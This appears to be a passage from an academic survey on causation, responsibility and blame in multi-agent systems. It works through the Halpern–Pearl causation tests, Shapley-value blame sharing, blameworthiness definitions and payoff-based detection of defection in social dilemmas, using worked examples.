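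The two approaches are closer than they look. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) combines six definitions of sufficiency with two of necessity to produce twelve tests, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "sufficient" means. Beckers prefers another of the twelve and finds that it does better on Halpern and Pearl's own examples, but he argues that examples alone cannot settle which test is right because there are too many of them and people's intuitions differ.

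### When agents react to one another

Holding facts fixed is riskier when they are other agents' actions, because those agents might have acted differently. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this problem in a standard model of teamwork in which each agent sees only part of the environment's state.

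In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a diner's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance and does nothing at the second, and the diner dies. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have used the second chance. We therefore have to intervene on both actions to save the diner, so a but-for test applied to sets of actions counts doing nothing as part of the cause of death. The Halpern–Pearl definition gives the better answer that the first poisoning alone is the cause, because it lets us hold fixed the fact that the assassin did nothing at the second chance.

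Holding another agent's action fixed can give the wrong answer about what caused an outcome. In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a diner's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the diner dies. If we hold the assassin's choice fixed and imagine the antidote in the wine, the diner lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the diner would have died either way.

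Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that considers what each agent knew when it acted:

1. Find a minimal set of actions that would have prevented the outcome had they been different, with all other actions following the agents' policies.
2. For each action in the set, check whether the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the changed course of events.
3. If so, the action belongs to the cause. If not, it is a contingency, meaning a condition under which the cause makes a difference.

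When the assassin has two chances to poison the water, the minimal set contains both actions. Only the first poisoning is a cause, because without it the assassin would have seen unpoisoned water instead of poisoned water at the second chance, which makes doing nothing then a contingency. When there are two drinks, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the diner, so the minimal set leaves out the bodyguard.

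To see how often the definitions differ, the researchers simulated a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. They analysed 250 games that one team failed to win, with four to eight cards per player. In games with six cards per player, that team makes 12 plays. In at least half of these six-card games, the Halpern–Pearl definition included two or more plays in causes when the new definition's information check would make them contingencies, and the but-for test did so for three or more. Correcting such discrepancies changed the agents' responsibility shares by a total of up to 50–112%, depending on how the researchers calculated the shares.

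These figures measure how far the older definitions depart from principles that the researchers themselves proposed. They show that the choice of definition matters in practice, but they don't establish which definition is right. The researchers also knew every policy and all the noise, and searched every alternative involving up to four actions. An investigator would rarely have that much information. Even in a simple game, an outcome can have many causes. In one five-card game, all four players matched every prize and drew 0–0, and the search found 19 combinations of causes, alternative plays and contingencies. For example, the team would have won if one player had opened with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5.

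Another option is to distinguish producing an outcome from making someone else's choice possible. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, say that an event "causes" an automatic event but only "enables" a decision. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat then harms Sam, John enabled Pat's action and Pat caused the harm. Under the but-for test, John's tip-off is as much a cause as Pat's attack if Pat could not have found Sam without it. Berreby and colleagues treat failures to act the same way, but count a failure only if the agent could have acted.

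### Failed team plans

An agent in a team may fail to do its task because it is unwilling or because another agent has not done an earlier task. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, turn a plan into a causal model that distinguishes these cases. For each task, the model has variables for whether the task's preconditions hold, whether the agent intends to do it, and whether the agent does it. In the model, the agent does the task exactly when the preconditions hold and it intends to do the task.

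In one example, one contractor must lay cables before another surfaces the road. If the cables are in place but the road has no surface, the plan failed because the second contractor was unwilling to do the work.

Now suppose the second contractor also has to prepare the site before the first can lay the cables, and nobody does anything. The second contractor's two failures are part of the cause. The first contractor never had a chance to work, so we can't tell from the trace whether it would have. It is part of the cause only if it was unwilling, because then the plan would have failed even if the second contractor had done both its tasks. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents were willing unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary. This protects blocked agents from unfair accusations, but it also benefits a blocked agent that had already decided not to work.

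The model assumes that every agent can do its task, so a contractor whose machine breaks down looks the same as one that stays at home. This simplification helps keep the time needed to check whether a set of events is a cause manageable. For these plans, it grows only polynomially with the size of the model, while in causal models generally the check can take impractically long.

### Causes and strategies

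Researchers on multi-agent systems often ask instead whether a group had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect this question to causation by turning a causal model into a tree of possible moves. Agents whose actions influence others move first, and each branch ends in the outcome of one combination of choices.

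In one example, a human driver and a driving assistant jointly control a car. The driver is distracted and there is an obstacle ahead, but a detection system signals the obstacle, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision. If the detection system had not signalled the obstacle, the assistant would have followed its usual rule and kept driving, and the car would have hit the obstacle. The signal is therefore a but-for cause of the safe outcome. The tree represents this as a strategy for the detection system that leads to a collision when the other agents follow their usual rules.

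Kerkhove and colleagues show that this correspondence holds in general. The actions of a minimal group of agents are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to avoid that outcome, provided that everyone else acted as the causal model prescribes. The others' policies are fixed, but their actions can change. A group may therefore have caused a harm even if determined opponents could have brought it about anyway.

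Some causes can be identified only when certain facts are held fixed. For these, the correspondence holds in a tree where those facts are already fixed, so an investigator has to know which facts to fix before using the correspondence. The method also covers only one known set of background conditions at a time, and it doesn't cover chance or feedback loops.

### Ranking possible worlds by normality

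The Halpern–Pearl definition lets an investigator consider any alternative action, however unusual. In the lake example, the stock collapses if the two agents together take more than 14 fish. One agent took its allowance of 6 and the other took 10. The stock would have survived if the first agent had taken 4, so under this definition its lawful catch is as much a cause of the collapse as the other agent's violation.

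In 2008, Halpern addressed this kind of problem by ranking possible worlds from more to less normal. As in Hitchcock and Knobe's proposal, breaking a rule can count as abnormal. Only a world at least as normal as the actual one can be used to show that an event was a cause. In the lake example, a world in which the second agent keeps to the limit is more normal than the actual one, so the violation is a cause. If agents normally take their full allowance, a world in which the first agent takes 4 and the second still takes 10 is less normal than the actual one, so the first agent's lawful catch is no longer a cause.

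The ranking is especially useful for failures to act. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and assigns one to a patient, but nobody treats the patient, who stays ill. Any of the doctors could have cured the patient, so under the but-for test all 100 omissions are causes. Halpern ranks worlds in which the assigned doctor treats the patient as the most normal, then worlds in which nobody does, then worlds in which another doctor does. Treatment by the assigned doctor is the only alternative more normal than what happened, so only that doctor's omission is a cause.

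Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock later used normality to rank causes as well as to exclude them. In their account, one event is a better cause than another if the most normal world that shows it to be a cause is more normal than the most normal world that shows the other to be one. Breaking a norm therefore tends to rank as a better cause than complying with one, which fits the experiments where people singled out the professor who took a pen.

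Considering normality also helps in some cases where one agent reacts to another. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee, and a friend then poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there, so that the bodyguard will look like a hero. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of the drinker's survival. But a world in which the friend adds poison when there is no antidote is highly abnormal, and if we exclude that world, the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

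However, the ranking does not solve the case of the two drinks. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that, given the assassin's policy, a world in which the poison and antidote end up in the same drink is less normal than the actual one. If such worlds are excluded, the bodyguard no longer counts as a cause of the death, but neither does the assassin, so the death is left without a cause.

### Should causation depend on norms?

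The main argument for including norms is that cases with the same equations can seem to have different causes. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either is enough to start a fire. The equation is "fire = lightning or match". For someone who drinks unpoisoned coffee containing an antidote, it is "survival = no poison or antidote". Both conditions on the right are true in each case. Yet people readily call the lightning and the match causes of the fire, while most deny that the antidote saved anyone. A definition that uses only the equations has to treat the two cases alike, so Halpern concludes that causation must involve something more.

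An opponent can answer that the equations leave out the relevant fact that the antidote did not neutralise any poison. If we add a variable for this fact, hold it at its actual value, and imagine that the assassin had poisoned the coffee, the victim dies. The assassin's restraint is then a cause by itself, and the antidote is no longer part of any cause. With the extra variable, we get the intuitive answer without appealing to norms.

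This answer does not work for the doctors, because the 99 unassigned doctors' omissions had the same physical effect as the assigned doctor's. Someone who wants to keep norms out of causation has to accept all 100 omissions as causes and then ask separately who had a duty to act. That sounds odd, but negligence law separates causation from duty in much the same way.

The best argument against including norms in the causal test is that doing so mixes two separate questions, whether an agent broke a rule and whether its conduct caused the outcome. If breaking a rule makes an agent's conduct more of a cause, the breach counts against the agent twice, and the causal test no longer checks the accusation independently. Two towns with different dumping laws could also agree on all the facts about the waste in a river and still disagree about what killed the fish. People do mix the two questions,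 but they also rated a festival-goer as more of a cause of a fire because he was not wearing a green cap, so their judgements are a doubtful guide for courts and monitors.

To decide whether a deviation caused an outcome, it seems safer to identify the causes without using norms, and then use norms to select among them. Someone who rejects the rule can then still check the causal finding, and the hospital can still begin its inquiry with the doctor it assigned.

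## Dividing responsibility among several agents

When waste from two companies together kills the fish in a river, a causal test can show that each company's dumping was part of the cause, but not how to split the cost of restocking. Splitting the cost requires a number for each agent. Methods for calculating these numbers differ in what they measure, and some do not produce shares that add up to 100%.

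### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that cause. Anything that was not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of the others had voted for the opponent, the result would have been 6–5, and any remaining supporter could have reversed it. The number of other votes that must change first, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If the candidate actually wins 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six supporters has degree 1.

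These degrees measure how close each voter came to being decisive, so they don't have to add up to 1 as shares would. They total 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. Engineers can use them to look for weak points in a system, since the system cannot succeed without a component that has degree 1 for its success.

Degrees of responsibility can also fail to reflect how much each agent contributed. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both support the winner. The small voter has degree 1/2 if the large voter could have split its votes evenly, because an even split would have made the small voter decisive.

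Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

Suppose neither car braked at the snowy junction, and each driver knew that the other would not. If car 1 had braked, it would have stopped with probability 0.8. Its failure to brake has degree of responsibility 1 if braking would have stopped it and 0 if not, so its degree of blame is 0.8. By the same reasoning, car 2's is 0.4. These figures add up to 1.2, so they would need rescaling before they could be used to divide a repair bill.

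### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that does divide a total exactly. It starts from a number v(S) for every group S of agents, such as the profit the group could make by itself. Imagine the agents joining one at a time, each receiving the amount by which v rises when it joins. This amount depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

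Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the size of group S, and the sum covers every group that does not contain agent i. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before agent i.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, apply this rule to blame. They rely on a theorem that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985, which shows that only the Shapley value has all three of these properties:

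- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total for the whole group.
- Symmetry: renaming the agents does not change what each receives.
- Strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large.

Some philosophers would reject efficiency. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the ingredients in combination and not in fixed amounts from each. On this view, a group can be to blame even if there is no correct way to divide the blame among its members.

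Young's theorem also does not determine what v should measure. At the junction, the choice of v can move all the responsibility from one car to the other.

### Two cars that did not brake

Mu and Najib let v(S) be the probability of a crash when the cars in S follow their actual policies and any other car does whatever makes a crash least likely. When neither car brakes, the values are as follows.

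| Cars that keep their actual policy | Resulting behaviour | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| neither | both brake | 0.12 |
| car 1 | only car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| car 2 | only car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| both | neither brakes | 1 |

If car 1 joins first, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6, adding 0.48, and car 2 then adds 0.4. If car 2 joins first, it adds 0.08 and car 1 then adds 0.8. The shares are the averages:

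- Car 1: (0.48 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.64
- Car 2: (0.08 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.24

They add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash when both cars brake, and Mu and Najib attribute it to nobody.

Car 1 has the larger share because its braking would have done more good. In this example, a car's share is half its own chance of stopping, multiplied by 1 plus the other car's chance of sliding. This gives 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 for car 1 and 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 for car 2. If car 2 were certain to stop, its share would rise to 0.6 and car 1's would fall to 0.4.

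This treatment of ability has the awkward consequence that neglecting a car can reduce its share of responsibility. If car 2's owner let the tyres wear until the car had only a 0.1 chance of stopping, car 2's share would fall to 0.06 and car 1's would rise to 0.76. The model would have to include maintenance as one of the owner's actions to assign the owner responsibility for the tyres.

The shares also describe the cars' policies rather than one particular crash. If both cars brake, slide and collide, all four values are 0.12, so both shares are 0. The same method can divide credit for a good outcome. When both cars brake, Mu and Najib give them 0.64 and 0.24 of the responsibility for passing safely, even though neither car's braking makes a difference when both stop.

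The calculation becomes slow with many agents. Finding the best behaviour for the agents outside one group takes only polynomial time, but the number of groups doubles with each additional agent, so 20 agents form more than a million groups. A program still has to examine every group, but Mu and Najib show that it needs only polynomial memory because it can discard each group's result after adding it to the total.

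### When only one car had to brake

Mu and Najib's method doesn't account for who had a duty to brake, and they leave norms to future work, but their calculation is easy to adapt. Suppose car 1 has priority, so only car 2 has to brake. We can then assume that each absent car follows this rule, with car 1 driving on and car 2 braking, instead of doing whatever best prevents a crash.

| Cars that keep their actual policy | Mu and Najib's values | Values under the priority rule |
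|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| car 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| car 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Car 1 now adds nothing to the risk in either order, so its share falls from 0.64 to 0. Car 2 adds 0.4 in both orders, so its share rises from 0.24 to 0.4. Neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.6, which is the risk of a crash when everyone obeys the rule. That risk is high because the rule gives priority to the car with the better grip, so an inquiry might reasonably consider the responsibility of whoever wrote the rule.

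If the rule required both cars to brake, the values would be the same as Mu and Najib's. Their method in effect treats every agent as having a duty to do whatever would best prevent the harm.

Under the priority rule, a share can also be negative. If car 1 brakes although it doesn't have to, and car 2 fails to brake, car 1's share is −0.64 and car 2's is 0.24. The negative share works as a credit for doing more than the rule required, and anyone using these shares to set fines would have to decide whether to pay it out.

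### Properties that conflict

The Shapley value can also give agents a bad incentive. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares five ways of blaming the members of a team for falling short of the best result they could have achieved together. Here v(S) is the amount the team would have gained if the members of S had switched to their best policies while the others kept theirs.

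Suppose Ann and Ben write a report together, and each can use an old program or a new one. The table gives the value of the result.

| | Ben uses the new program | Ben uses the old program |
|---|---|---|
| Ann uses the new program | 10 | 0 |
| Ann uses the old program | 3 | 4 |

Ann insists on the old program, so Ben does best for the team by using it too. They then fall 6 short of the ideal. Neither could have improved the result alone, so the Shapley value assigns each of them a blame of 3. If Ben uses the new program instead, they fall 7 short. Ann could have recovered all 7 by switching, while Ben could have recovered only 1, so his share of the blame is 0.5. Ben therefore gets less blame for the choice that leaves the team worse off.

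Triantafyllou and colleagues call the property that fails here "performance monotonicity". It requires that an agent never receive more blame for switching to a policy that serves the team at least as well, while the other agents' policies stay the same. They proved that no method of assigning blame can satisfy it together with efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that agents who make no difference to any group receive no blame.

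One alternative is to blame each agent for its marginal contribution, the amount it could have gained for the team by itself. Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose average participation as a compromise. This method divides what each group could have gained equally among those of its members who make a difference to at least one group, then averages the shares over all groups.

| Method | Ben's blame if he uses the old program | Ben's blame if he uses the new program | Total blame if both use the old program |
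|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average participation | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Marginal contribution gives Ben the right incentive but assigns no blame when he and Ann both use the old program, even though together they lose 6. Average participation also gives him the right incentive here, but it leaves 4 of the 6 unassigned. In general, it guarantees only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies when the change of policy doesn't alter which agents make a difference.

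The researchers tested the methods in two small simulations. In one, an agent steers through a grid with dangerous squares, and a second agent can override it, with a penalty for each override. The second agent plans using a model of the first, and the team does best when this model is correct. Marginal contribution and average participation gave the second agent the least blame when its model was correct. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, a similar rule that gives every group equal weight, did not.

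In the other simulation, four agents all chose the wrong action, and the researchers varied how many would have had to choose differently for the group to succeed. When one was enough, marginal contribution assigned each agent blame for the whole loss, so the total blame was four times the loss. When two were needed, it assigned no blame, because no agent could have changed the outcome alone. In that case, the Banzhaf index assigned total blame greater than the loss. The Shapley value always assigned total blame equal to the loss, while average participation assigned less as success required more agents to choose differently.

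### When the policies are uncertain

Investigators usually have to estimate agents' policies from traces. When Triantafyllou and colleagues calculated Shapley values from a single best estimate, the method typically gave agents too much blame, and the excess grew as the estimate became more uncertain.

One proposed safeguard draws on William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An agent should never receive more blame merely because the investigator doesn't know the agents' policies. The investigator therefore considers every combination of policies that fits the evidence and gives each agent the lowest blame it would receive under any of them. If the true policies are among those considered, no agent receives more blame than it would under the true policies.

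The drawback of this safeguard is that it assigns less blame as uncertainty grows. With it, marginal contribution assigned no blame even when the possible errors were fairly small. Average participation stayed closest to the figures it would have given with full knowledge, but the Shapley value still distributed more blame. Agents may behave worse if this caution leads them to expect to escape blame.

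Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. A manager who wants Ben to adapt to Ann's choice has reason to avoid the Shapley value, while a court that must divide a fixed sum needs efficiency. The safeguard covers only uncertainty about policies. The researchers knew exactly how each simulated environment worked, but people rarely know this about a real road or lake.

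### What the agent believed and what prevention would have cost

None of these shares depends on what an agent knew. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blameworthiness that does. It starts with the difference the agent believed its choice would make to the probability of the outcome, and then reduces this figure if the alternative would have been costly:

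blameworthiness = (drop in probability under the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

N must exceed the cost of every available action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. If there are several alternatives, the agent's blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any of them.

Suppose car 2 doesn't brake. If its driver was sure that car 1 would not brake either, braking would have lowered the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.6, a drop of 0.4. If the extra cost of braking was 10 and N is 100, the driver's blameworthiness is 0.4 × (100 − 10)/100 = 0.36. If the driver was sure that car 1 would brake, braking would have lowered the probability only from 0.2 to 0.12, and the blameworthiness is 0.072. Someone who could have saved a stranger only by dying may have a blameworthiness close to 0 because the cost is so high, even though the sacrifice would certainly have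 worked.

This definition relies on the agent's own beliefs, so an agent could avoid blame by holding a convenient one. A drunk driver may sincerely think the risk of an accident is low, and a doctor may not know about a drug's side effects because they never read the warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the investigator to use the beliefs the agent ought to have had. Someone then has to decide what a reasonable driver or doctor would have believed, so the calculation again depends on norms.

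*The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) presents a logic in which the degree of blameworthiness is the cost of the sacrifice that would have prevented the outcome.

### Groups that could have coordinated

Measuring blame individually can assign almost no blame to each member of a large group. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 people fish in a lake, and the stock will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least 10 others to overfish, and so does the same. Since no one could have saved the stock alone, each has a blameworthiness close to 0. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is also small, at 1/91, because one person's choice would have mattered only if 90 others had held back.

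Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the blameworthiness of the group. They use the same formula but replace the individual's alternative action with what the group could have done by coordinating, such as installing sensors or introducing fines. The group's blameworthiness is low if the people fishing share no language and coordination would have taken enormous effort, but high if a system of fines would have worked with little effort. The Shapley value then divides the group's blameworthiness among its members.

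In their longer example, the seven members of a committee want a bill to pass but have reasons to vote against it themselves. The bill needs four votes, and five members vote no. Member 1 believes that each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believes that a group of n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n, and that switching her own vote would cost a further 2,000.

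| Member | What differs from member 1 | Group's blameworthiness | Member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | switching her own vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | thinks pressure is less effective (3n points) | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 6 | voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 6 gets some blame even though she voted the right way, because she could have pressured the others. Member 3 gets slightly more than member 1 even though the group's total is lower, because her own vote matters more when pressure is less effective. Each row uses that member's own beliefs, so the shares in the table do not sum to any one group total. To divide a single total, an investigator would have to use one set of beliefs and costs for every member.

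Estimating the cost of coordination is the hard part in practice. Friedenberg and Halpern say that a full model of how a group might have organised itself could be impossible to build, so they treat these costs as given. Like Mu and Najib, they leave out how far each agent departed from a legal norm, although they note that courts may consider this. The law also doesn't always limit a defendant's liability to their own share. Under joint and several liability, an injured party can recover the full amount from any one defendant, who must then try to recover part of it from the others.

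### What an agent could have prevented

Other researchers use logic to give yes-or-no answers. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) say that a group is to blame for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the group had a combination of actions that would have prevented it, whatever everyone else did. In the lake example, any 91 of the 100 people are to blame, but no smaller group is, because 91 is the fewest who could have guaranteed, by holding back, that no more than 9 overfished.

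Under one of their axioms, if a group is to blame, so is every larger group that contains it. Blaming "the fishing industry" therefore does not imply that every member could have done something.

This definition is strict because a group is to blame only if it had a guaranteed way to prevent the outcome. At the junction, both cars may slide even if both brake, so no group could have been certain of preventing the crash. Under this definition, nobody is to blame when neither car brakes, although Mu and Najib's method attributes 0.88 of the probability of a crash to the two cars.

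A group may also have been able to prevent an outcome without knowing how. In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), Naumov and Tao describe a truck whose brakes fail as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car sees the danger and knows that either slowing down or speeding up will avoid a collision, but can't tell which without knowing the truck's exact speed. The car's driver slows down, and the vehicles collide. Speeding up would have prevented the collision, but Naumov and Tao think a court would be unlikely to hold the driver responsible.

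They therefore blame an agent only if the same action would have worked in every situation the agent could not distinguish from the actual one. A driver who does not know the truck's speed is not to blame, because slowing down fails if the truck is slow and speeding up fails if it is fast. A self-driving car that had received the truck's speed by radio would be to blame, because it could have known which action would work.

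The definition assumes that members of a group pool what they know. If a passenger knew the truck's speed and the driver controlled the car, the two together are to blame, even if the passenger had no time to speak. Under Friedenberg and Halpern's measure, the two could be blameless, because it takes into account how hard it is to communicate.

A trace rarely records what an agent knew or what it would have given up by acting differently, so investigators often have to ask the agent. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, distinguish this process, accountability, from assigning blame. Accountability presupposes that the agent has obligations to someone, who can ask it to explain its conduct, question the explanation and then reach a judgement. The agent can point out circumstances beyond its control, and the result may be a better procedure instead of a penalty.

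### Responsibility without an alternative

Most of these methods assume that agents are responsible for an outcome only if they could have acted otherwise. Philosophers call this the principle of alternative possibilities, and Harry Frankfurt attacked it in 1969 with a kind of example that we can adapt to the junction. Suppose someone has fitted car 2, without the driver's knowledge, with a device that will disable its brakes if the driver touches the pedal. The driver decides to save time by not braking, so the device never operates, and the cars crash. The driver could not have braked, but the device played no part in the decision, so it seems odd for the device to excuse the driver.

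Because car 2 cannot brake, its share of responsibility under Mu and Najib's method falls from 0.24 to 0, and car 1's rises from 0.64 to 0.8. Car 2's driver is not to blame under Naumov and Tao's definitions either.

A defender of the principle can reply that the driver could still have tried to brake. On this view, the driver is responsible for not trying, but not for the car's failure to stop. Frankfurt's supporters answer that the device could respond to an earlier sign, such as a twitch that always precedes a decision to brake. The driver's only alternative would then be an involuntary twitch, which seems too slight to make anyone responsible.

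Another reply is to give up the principle but keep the counterfactual reasoning. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, blameworthiness depends on how much difference the driver believed braking would make. A driver who didn't know about the device and expected car 1 not to brake would therefore have a blameworthiness of 0.36, the same as without the device. The Halpern–Pearl test of causation also lets an investigator hold fixed the fact that the device never operated. With the device off, braking would have stopped car 2 with probability 0.4, so the decision not to brake may still have been a cause of the crash.

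This second reply seems stronger, because it explains why a device that did nothing should not change our opinion of the driver. Someone deciding whether to trust the driver again needs to know that the driver didn't try to brake. The device still matters to an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash, and who therefore needs to know that car 2 could not have braked.

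## Detecting defection and collusion from payoffs

Investigators usually divide responsibility after harm has happened, but an agent that deals repeatedly with the same partner needs to know sooner whether the partner is keeping their agreement. The agent often has no list of permitted actions to check, but it can compare the payoff from the partner's action with the payoff the expected action would have brought.

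### What the partner gained

The two firms that could sue each other faced a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated version, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the payoff table lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

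A player using the well-known strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Tit-for-tat requires actions that are labelled as cooperation or defection, and most environments have no such labels. In a game called Coins, for example, two players move around a small board, and a step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection in itself. Coins of two colours appear on the board, one colour for each player. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

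Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed a strategy for such games called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The agent first learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. The cooperative policy maximises the players' total payoff, and under the selfish policy each player maximises its own. During a game, the agent measures what the partner gains from an action as

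D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*),

where s is the state, a is the action the partner took, and a* is the action the cooperative policy prescribes. Q is the total payoff the partner can expect if it takes that action and both players cooperate from then on. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. If the partner took the prescribed action, D is 0. If not, the agent simulates the game many times from that state. The partner takes its actual action in half of the runs and the prescribed action in the other half, and D is the difference in its average payoff.
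2. The agent adds D to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for k rounds. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times the total, where α is greater than 1.
4. The agent then resets the total to 0 and cooperates again.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the partner defects once in the prisoner's dilemma. It gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In a punishing round both players defect, so the partner gets 1 instead of 3 and loses 2. One punishing round would only cancel the gain, so the agent needs two. Over the three rounds the partner then earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, whereas cooperating would have earned it 9. (This assumes that later payoffs count as much as earlier ones and that α is below 2.)

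Each round of punishment lowers the agent's payoff by 2 too. A higher threshold makes false alarms less likely when the simulations are inaccurate, but lets some defection go unpunished. With a threshold of 3, the partner could defect once and keep the gain of 2.

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that if cooperation is worth sufficiently more than mutual defection, even a partner that knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating whenever the agent does. They also ran tournaments in the game Coins. In the table, "safety" is an agent's payoff against a selfish partner minus what it would have earned by being selfish too. "Incentive" is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the agent than by being selfish.

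| Strategy | Payoff against itself | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Selfish forever after any unexpected action | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The strategy in the third row compares actions instead of payoffs. It did no better than always acting selfishly, because two cooperative agents that learned separately rarely make exactly the same moves. If the partner takes a different route to the same coin, its payoff is unchanged, so approximate Markov tit-for-tat ignores the difference.

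The measure counts the partner's gain but not the agent's loss, so a partner that blocked the agent out of spite, without gaining anything, would add nothing to the measured total. The results also depend on the choice of baseline, which here is the action that maximises the total payoff. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that people often care about how the total payoff is shared as well as how large it is.

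### Judging a partner by results

An agent cannot calculate the gain from an action that it did not see. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, describe an agent that looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold

T = (1 − α) × R_CC + α × R_CD,

and is selfish otherwise. R_CC is what it would earn on average if both players cooperated, R_CD is what it would earn by cooperating with a selfish partner, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is.

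In the prisoner's dilemma, R_CC is 3 and R_CD is 0, so with α = 0.2 the threshold is 2.4. Suppose both players cooperate for three rounds and the partner defects in the fourth. The agent's average payoff falls to 9/4 = 2.25, which is below the threshold, so it defects in the fifth round. If the partner cooperates in that round, the agent gets 5, its average rises to 2.8, and it cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". If the partner defects instead, the average falls to 2 and the agent keeps defecting.

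One test of the method used a game in which two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. A young fish is worth 1, but if an agent leaves it alone, it matures as it swims across and is then worth 3 to the other agent. Two agents using the method earned an average of 125 each, compared with 141 for two unconditional cooperators and 64 for two selfish agents. Against a selfish partner, an agent using the method earned 3 less than if it had been selfish from the start, while an unconditional cooperator earned 36 less.

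This method needs far less computation than simulating the consequences of every unexpected action, but it can be slow to detect defection. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the partner could defect 25 times in a row before the agent's average fell to 2.4. Rare but severe harm causes a similar problem. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the two methods in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores earns 1 point and the opponent loses 2. They then replaced the 2-point penalty with a 10% chance of losing 20 points, which has the same average.

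| Penalty for the opponent | Method | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points every time | own rewards | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 points every time | partner's predicted gain | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| 20 points, one time in ten | own rewards | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| 20 points, one time in ten | partner's predicted gain | −3.1 | 2.5 |

With the rare penalty, selfish partners could exploit the agent that judged by its own rewards, because a game of 1,000 steps was too short for the losses to show reliably. Such an agent can also mistake bad luck for defection. The method that predicts the partner's gain fails when the agent cannot see the partner's actions or predict their consequences.

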